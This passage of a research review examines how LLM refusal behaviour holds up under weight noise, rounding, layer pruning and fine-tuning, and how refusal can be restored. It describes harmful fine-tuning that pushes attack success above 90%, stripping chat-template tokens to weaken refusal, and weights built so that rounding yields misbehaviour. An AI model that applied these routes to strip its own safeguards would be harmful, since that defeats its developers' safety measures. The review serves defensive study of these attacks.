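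The comparison has two weaknesses. The harmful examples came from AdvBench, which also supplied the refusal test, so training on requests similar or identical to those in the test could explain some of the collapse. The benign direction came from the developer's own release, which was trained on data similar to the original data. Training on a customer's private dataset could move the model in a much more harmful direction, as the instruction data did.

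Testing models along a straight line between the original and finished weights can show how safety varies along that line. Training may have followed a curved path, though, and this test can't show whether that path entered a sensitive region.

### What tolerance to noise guarantees

Chen and colleagues argue that a wide basin for random noise limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even in the worst direction. Their proof concerns a smoothed model, whose score is the average over many copies with different Gaussian noise added to their weights. If the smoothed model scores p under noise of standard deviation σ, then after a move of length D in any direction its score is at least

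Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution function.

Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies in a cloud around the original weights are safe, so p = 0.9. In the worst arrangement, the unsafe 10% all lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud. If a fine-tuning update of length σ moves the whole cloud straight towards that boundary, the centre ends up 0.28σ from it, and 61% of the copies remain safe.

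With σ = 0.003, here is how quickly the guarantee weakens:

| Length of the move | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed score | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

For a move of length 0.003, the bound guarantees a score of only 0.61, although the noise has a length of about 260 in a model with 7.6 billion weights. The noise is long because it adds a little movement in each of billions of directions. In any single direction, it typically moves the weights by only 0.003, and the bound applies to deliberate moves on that scale.

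Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further than the guarantee covers. The ten harmful steps in Qwen2.5-7B moved them a distance of 26.9, nearly 9,000 times σ, where the guaranteed score is effectively zero. If a model tolerated twice as much noise, the guarantee would cover twice the distance, but that distance would still be measured in thousandths.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, not to the single set of weights that people normally run. To use it, a developer would need to run many copies of the model with noise added to the weights and average their outcomes. For an ordinary chat model, a wide basin is still useful evidence of how well the model tolerates random damage, but the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee against harmful fine-tuning.

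### A basin with different widths

If sensitivity varies between directions, a safety basin can't have a single width. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the width along two directions. The alignment direction is the difference between the chat model's weights and its base model's. The harmful direction comes from fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples. The table gives, on a relative scale, the largest perturbation each model tolerated before its safety crossed a fixed threshold.

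| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

All three models stayed safe under far larger changes along the alignment direction than along others. The team calls this a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin in another. The basin can't be equally safe at both ends, because moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction turns the chat model back into the base model, which has little or no safety training.

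Movement at right angles to the alignment direction is not generally dangerous, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat it as the main source of harm. They found that harmful updates to Llama-2-7B were almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But a random direction with a cosine of 0.0085 also has more than 99.99% of its squared length at right angles to the alignment direction. If such movement were generally dangerous, even a little random noise would destroy refusal, but models have a safety basin within which they still refuse despite the noise.

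The cosine for random directions, 0.0085, is also suspiciously large, since the typical value for 7 billion weights is about 0.00001. We would expect 0.0085 with roughly 9,000 dimensions, so the comparison probably used far fewer dimensions than the full set of weights. Either way, we can't tell much about where an update points from knowing that it is at right angles to one direction.

The training method that the team builds on this idea does seem to work. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss,

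λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²,

where C⊥ keeps the part of the weight change ΔW at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ is now the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest about classifying news articles. The share of harmful replies was 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with the penalty, while accuracy on the news task was 84.3% in both cases.

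The penalty may have worked for a simpler reason, which is that it mostly keeps the weights close to where they started. If the alignment direction is a single vector, almost any update is nearly at right angles to it, so penalising movement at right angles restricts nearly the whole update. The team also tried the reverse, penalising only movement along the alignment direction, and harmful replies remained frequent. They take this as evidence for the narrow basin, but this penalty leaves nearly the whole update free, so it would do little under either explanation. Comparing the original penalty with one on movement in every direction, adjusted to produce updates of the same total length, would show whether the alignment direction contributes anything.

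## What survives damage, what survives fine-tuning, and what can be restored

Anyone who kept the original weights can undo all of these changes by reloading them. But many users have only the altered copy, or want to keep what the model learned in fine-tuning, so it matters whether the altered weights still contain what the model needs to refuse requests. Researchers met a similar issue in the 1980s with much smaller networks, which tolerated damage well but quickly forgot what they had learned when trained on something new.

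### Damage and interference in small networks

Connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, spread each memory over many connections and used each connection for many memories. Suppose 100 connections vote on the answer to a question, 70 for the right answer and 30 against. Removing 50 at random leaves the right answer ahead by 20 votes, give or take 5. With only 10 connections left, it ties or loses 14% of the time. Memories with narrower majorities fail earlier, so the network's performance declines gradually, which connectionists called graceful degradation. The decline is gradual partly because the majorities differ. If every memory began with a 70–30 split, few would fail until more than 80 connections had gone.

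Because connections are shared, though, new learning can damage old learning. For example, a network with two weights, (1, 0), that multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the results gives the correct answer, 1, for the input (1, 0). Suppose it is then trained to answer −1 for the input (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the old one. Gradient descent moves the weights along the new input until they reach (−0.44, −1.08). The network then answers the new input correctly, but it gives −0.44 instead of 1 for the old one.

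The weights (1, −3) would have given both answers correctly, so the network could have stored both. It lost the old answer because it trained only on the new one. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) called this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Random damage changes a memory's many connections in unrelated directions, so the changes partly cancel out, whereas training on a similar input changes them all in the same direction.

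Graceful degradation resembles brain injury, which often removes an ability only in part, but the similarity is limited. A stroke destroys tissue in one place, whereas rounding changes almost every weight slightly and pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. Surviving brain tissue can reorganise itself, while a damaged model stays as it is until someone retrains it. Fine-tuning is closer to learning than to injury, but it can make a model lose old abilities within minutes, which rarely happens to people learning a new subject.

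### Hidden or erased

A model that fails a test may have lost the relevant knowledge or only access to it. Psychologists have long distinguished the two by measuring "savings", which is how much faster someone relearns a forgotten list than they first learned it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that connectionist networks also show savings, and that training them on unrelated material can bring back memories they had lost.

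*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) applied a similar test to a language model. As the model learned a second task, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining it at that point on half of the first task's data restored the accuracy to nearly 100%, and the same retraining after the second task was complete restored it to 96%. Most of the knowledge that seemed lost was therefore still in the model but had become inaccessible.

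Palit and colleagues explain how this can happen. They represent the input for fact i as

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one, and α sets how much the facts share. Training on new facts then moves the internal state for every old fact by roughly −α times the average error on the new ones. If the new answers have something in common, this shift favors them over all the old answers at once, but it barely changes the differences between old facts. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and do the lasting damage.

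In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on new facts and then removed the largest single direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts the model had lost, whereas removing a random direction of the same length had no effect. When the new facts were arbitrary, such as randomly chosen employers for invented people, recall of old facts also recovered during training without any repair, but not when the new facts followed a pattern the model could keep using.

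Ordinary instruction data could hide refusal in the same way, because every example trains the model to answer. This is only a hypothesis, since the experiments were on facts in a single pretrained model. It would fit the run by Wang, Hu and colleagues in which refusal fell early in fine-tuning and largely recovered by step 300.

### Recognition without refusal

Fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after they have stopped refusing. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models that are used for coding, each on 300 harmful examples. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, stayed above 0.97 in the later layers. Yet the models answered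 97 to 98% of harmful requests on a cybersecurity test.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the team trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the information may have survived in a different form from the one that used to trigger refusal. Harmful and harmless requests also tend to use different words, which a model could track without any safety training. Zhao and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence, because the harmfulness signal they had already identified barely changed in fine-tuned models.

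A model can recognise a harmful request but fail to refuse it, even when its weights have not changed. Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction, and refusal of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar structure in five model families. If recognition and refusal are already partly separate, fine-tuning can weaken refusal without affecting recognition.

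*When Safety Routing Breaks* looked for where refusal failed inside Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. It converted each layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. The score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher, outweighing a refusal signal that remained.

The study's causal test is less informative. Copying the last layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, but this was almost inevitable because only a rescaling and the conversion to token scores come after that layer. Copying an earlier layer's activation is a better test of where the damage is, and its effect was larger at later layers.

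The same team also made replies begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of the model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that safety-related representations survived. But a similar opening also stopped Llama 2's base model, which had no safety training, from giving harmful answers.

Harmful fine-tuning can damage both the opening of a refusal and the rest of it. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code and grouped 110 requests by the model's initial probability of refusing.

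| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Began refusing, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Measuring the refusal margin at the first token would make this model look much safer than it is. The team's defence trains the model to preserve both the original first-token probabilities and complete refusals. Combining these objectives worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test, which suggests that starting a refusal and continuing it can fail separately.

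The damage also spread across subjects. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from general topics raised attack success on three malicious coding tests to 92–98%, more than fine-tuning on harmful coding examples did. This is easier to explain if fine-tuning weakens a link shared by many subjects than if it erases what the model knows about each one.

### What returns after layers are removed

Removing layers from a model damages refusal and other abilities. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between two and seven layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66 to 97% of unsafe prompts, while the cut-down models refused 29 to 51%. Scores fell to at most 5% of their original level on function calling (writing correct instructions for software tools) and to at most 7% on maths.

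Llama-3.2-1B declined sharply as layers were removed. After losing one of its 16 layers, it kept at least 75% of its score on every ability except maths. With two layers gone, it could no longer call functions at all, and with four gone, five of its six abilities were at chance level. Each layer carries out a step that later layers rely on, so a layer is less replaceable than a single connection.

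The team then retrained the models with LoRA on a mixture of six kinds of data, using answers that the original models had written. One-sixth of the training tokens came from a safety set that included harmful requests. The table shows each score as a percentage of the original model's score after the layers were removed, after 1 million tokens of retraining, and after 4.48 million tokens.

| Model | Function calls | Maths | Refusal score |
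|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 → 88 → 90 | 7 → 38 → 58 | 75 → 104 → 102 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 54 → 62 | 0 → 21 → 29 | 80 → 96 → 100 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5 → 93 → 77 | 6 → 15 → 34 | 77 → 104 → 97 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4 → 97 → 98 | 2 → 21 → 37 | 85 → 96 → 98 |

Refusal and most function calling returned, but maths recovered slowly, even though the training data included problems from the same collection as the test. Calling a function may depend largely on getting the format right, which a model can relearn from a few hundred examples, whereas solving a maths problem requires several correct steps in a row.

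The refusal score averages the rate at which a model refuses unsafe prompts and the rate at which it answers harmless ones, so a large fall in one can be offset by a rise in the other. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Another retraining mixture, which contained no safety data, produced a copy that refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The copy's refusal score was 99% of the original's, although it refused unsafe prompts only about half as often.

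That copy also suggests that refusal doesn't return just because other abilities do. It refused about as many unsafe prompts as the least damaged of the four models did before any retraining. But it was retrained on answers to ordinary requests, and such training can weaken refusal by itself, so the test can't show whether repairing the other abilities helped refusal.

Dhoka and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for phrases. This method agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 replies, but some of the lost refusals may have been replaced by gibberish rather than harmful answers.

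### Refusal from a few examples

Restoring refusal after fine-tuning can take much less training than the fine-tuning itself. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples reduced attack success to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusal.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the number to one. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal of a request to bypass security checks. These are the attack success rates:

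| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair barely affected performance on the tasks that other fine-tuned copies had learned. For GPT-4.1, the repair used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, and attack success fell from 12.4% to zero.

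The choice of example matters. In Llama-2-7B, general refusals lowered attack success from 95.2% to between 0 and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. The team used a search algorithm to choose the best example from 256 candidates, so a refusal picked at random might not work as well.

They attribute this to different refusals pushing the weights in similar directions. The gradients from three general refusals had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient over many refusals, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Most of the gradient's squared length also lay in about 20 directions per matrix. Some of that concentration is unavoidable in a short exchange, whatever its content, because each token adds only one direction to the gradient.

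Quick recovery fits the idea that fine-tuning disconnects refusal from the recognition of harmful requests instead of erasing both. But it doesn't prove this, because refusing may be easy to learn. A savings test would give the same ten examples to a base model that had never had safety training. If the base model needed many more examples to refuse as reliably, the fine-tuned model must have kept something useful. If ten were enough for both, the speed of recovery would be little evidence of what survived.

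The recovered models may also have started refusing too much, as happened when Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model on refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* checked ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which a model can often answer correctly in a test even if it would refuse them in a chat. Zhang and colleagues included open-ended conversations, where the scores held up, so their models hadn't begun to refuse everything. A harder test for excessive refusal would use harmless prompts that look dangerous.

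Some damage remained after refusal returned. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples cut the MMLU score of one version of Llama-3.1-8B from 66.5% to 30.6%, close to guessing, and the 50 safety examples raised it only to 32.7%. With LoRA, the score was 64.5% before the repair and 65.6% after it. The small recovery after full fine-tuning doesn't show that knowledge was erased, since 50 refusals are unlikely to restore access to history or biology even if the model still had that knowledge. Fifty examples of general questions would have been a fairer test.

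Developers can also repair a model by using information from the original model instead of new examples. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) gradually resets a small set of safety-related weights to their original values and undoes any resets that harm performance on the new task. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds the original model's refusal direction to the fine-tuned weights. The success of this method suggests the later parts of the model still respond to that direction, even if harmful prompts no longer activate it strongly enough.

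### Rounding a model after fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a model before rounding its weights to save memory. Under the noise model of margins, the effect of rounding should depend on how much the fine-tuning has already weakened refusal. Suppose a model's refusal margins and the noise added by rounding both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Mean margin | Refusal before rounding | Refusal after rounding |
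|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| After mild fine-tuning | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | −2 | 2% | 8% |

Rounding the weights barely changes the original model's refusal rate, lowers the mildly fine-tuned model's by 8 percentage points, and slightly raises the harmful model's. Testing rounding only on the original model and fine-tuning only at full precision would therefore underestimate the combined loss in the mildly fine-tuned model.

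Real tests haven't shown such a large interaction. *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (2024) found that fine-tuning generally made jailbreaks more successful, while the effects of rounding varied. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024), Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmful or obedience-inducing examples, then rounded them with GPTQ or to 8 bits. Neither rounding method changed attack success by more than 3 points in their main tests.

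Rounding preserves much of a fine-tuning update even when the individual changes are smaller than the rounding step. Suppose fine-tuning raises 1,000 weights by 0.01 each and the permitted values are 0.1 apart. Most of the weights still round to the same value, but about 100 cross a boundary and move by 0.1. The average change is still about 0.01, so the rounded model keeps much of what it learned from the update.

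### Rounding only the update

Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they kept the original weights at full precision and compressed only the difference that fine-tuning had made. Their method, BitDelta, replaces the fine-tuned weights W_f with

W₀ + γ sign(W_f − W₀),

where W₀ holds the original weights and γ is a single number for each matrix. If fine-tuning changed four weights by 0.04, −0.01, 0.01 and −0.02, the initial γ is their average size, 0.02, and the compressed changes are 0.02, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.02. The method then adjusts γ so that the outputs match the fine-tuned model's on sample text. Companies can use it to store many customised models as one full copy plus a small file for each customer.

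The table gives attack success rates for models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Whole model rounded (GPTQ, 8-bit) | Only the update compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 24% | 24%, 24% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 26% | 28%, 26% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 93% | 94%, 93% | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B | 27% | 24% | 26%, 23% | 25% |

Compression removed most of the harmful behaviour that fine-tuning had added to the Llama models and some of what it had added to Mistral. Fine-tuning had not made Qwen more harmful on this test.

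The exact rates are doubtful. The paper counts an attack as successful if its harmfulness score is above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. For the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, it reports an average score of 3.69, but if only 26% of replies scored above 3, the average can't be higher than 3.52. The average score also falls after compression, from 3.69 to 1.46, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

One possible reason is that compression shortens the update. If the individual weight changes follow a normal distribution, the compressed update, before γ is adjusted, moves about 64% as far in the original direction and adds a perpendicular error about half as long as the original update. As with weight averaging, moving 36% of the way back toward the starting weights could restore most of the refusals. Multiplying the uncompressed update by 0.64 would test this. If attack success fell as much as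 it does with compression, the gain would come from the shorter distance rather than the rounding.

Compressing the fine-tuning update also removes some useful learning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions raised its accuracy on trivia questions from 48.2% to 63.9%, and compressing the update lowered it to 57.6%. This removed 40% of the gain, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a drop of under 10%. In Llama-2-13B, compression removed 54% of the gain.

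Later methods choose what to remove more deliberately. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) deletes the LoRA layers that depart most from the original model. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety during rounding, and reports repairing a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. These methods are designed to restore safety, so they don't show that ordinary rounding repairs refusal. Egashira and colleagues did the opposite, designing weights so that rounding would produce misbehaviour.

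Other work combines fine-tuning and rounding without such a benefit. *Q-resafe* tested models that were fine-tuned on ten examples encouraging absolute obedience and then had their weights rounded, and concluded that strong original safety training was not enough to protect them. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, considers the opposite order, where users train a LoRA on top of weights already rounded to 4 bits, and proposes projecting the altered weights back towards directions associated with safety.

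### Four kinds of change compared

The entries below describe typical results in the models tested, and each kind of change has exceptions. Reloading the original weights reverses all four.

| Change | Direction | Effect on general ability | What remains | Ease of repair without the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Unrelated to refusal, so most of it misses the sensitive directions | Often fails at about the same noise level as refusal | Most firm refusals, up to the edge of the basin | Little tested; extra safety training beforehand reduces the loss |
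| Rounding of weights | Set by the weights and the format; can favour refusing or answering | Usually small at 4 bits, but some copies break | Usually the refusal direction and most firm refusals | Safety training can help; a broken copy may need converting again |
| Removal of weights or layers | Usually chosen to spare general ability, not refusal | Large after heavy pruning; maths and function calls collapse when layers go | Some refusals, often in a less coherent model | Retraining with safety data restores refusal, but maths only partly |
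| Fine-tuning | Follows a gradient, which can point almost straight at refusal | Often small with LoRA or little data; severe after long full fine-tuning | Information about harm, and at least part of the refusal mechanism | One to 50 well-chosen refusals can be enough, though lost knowledge may not return |
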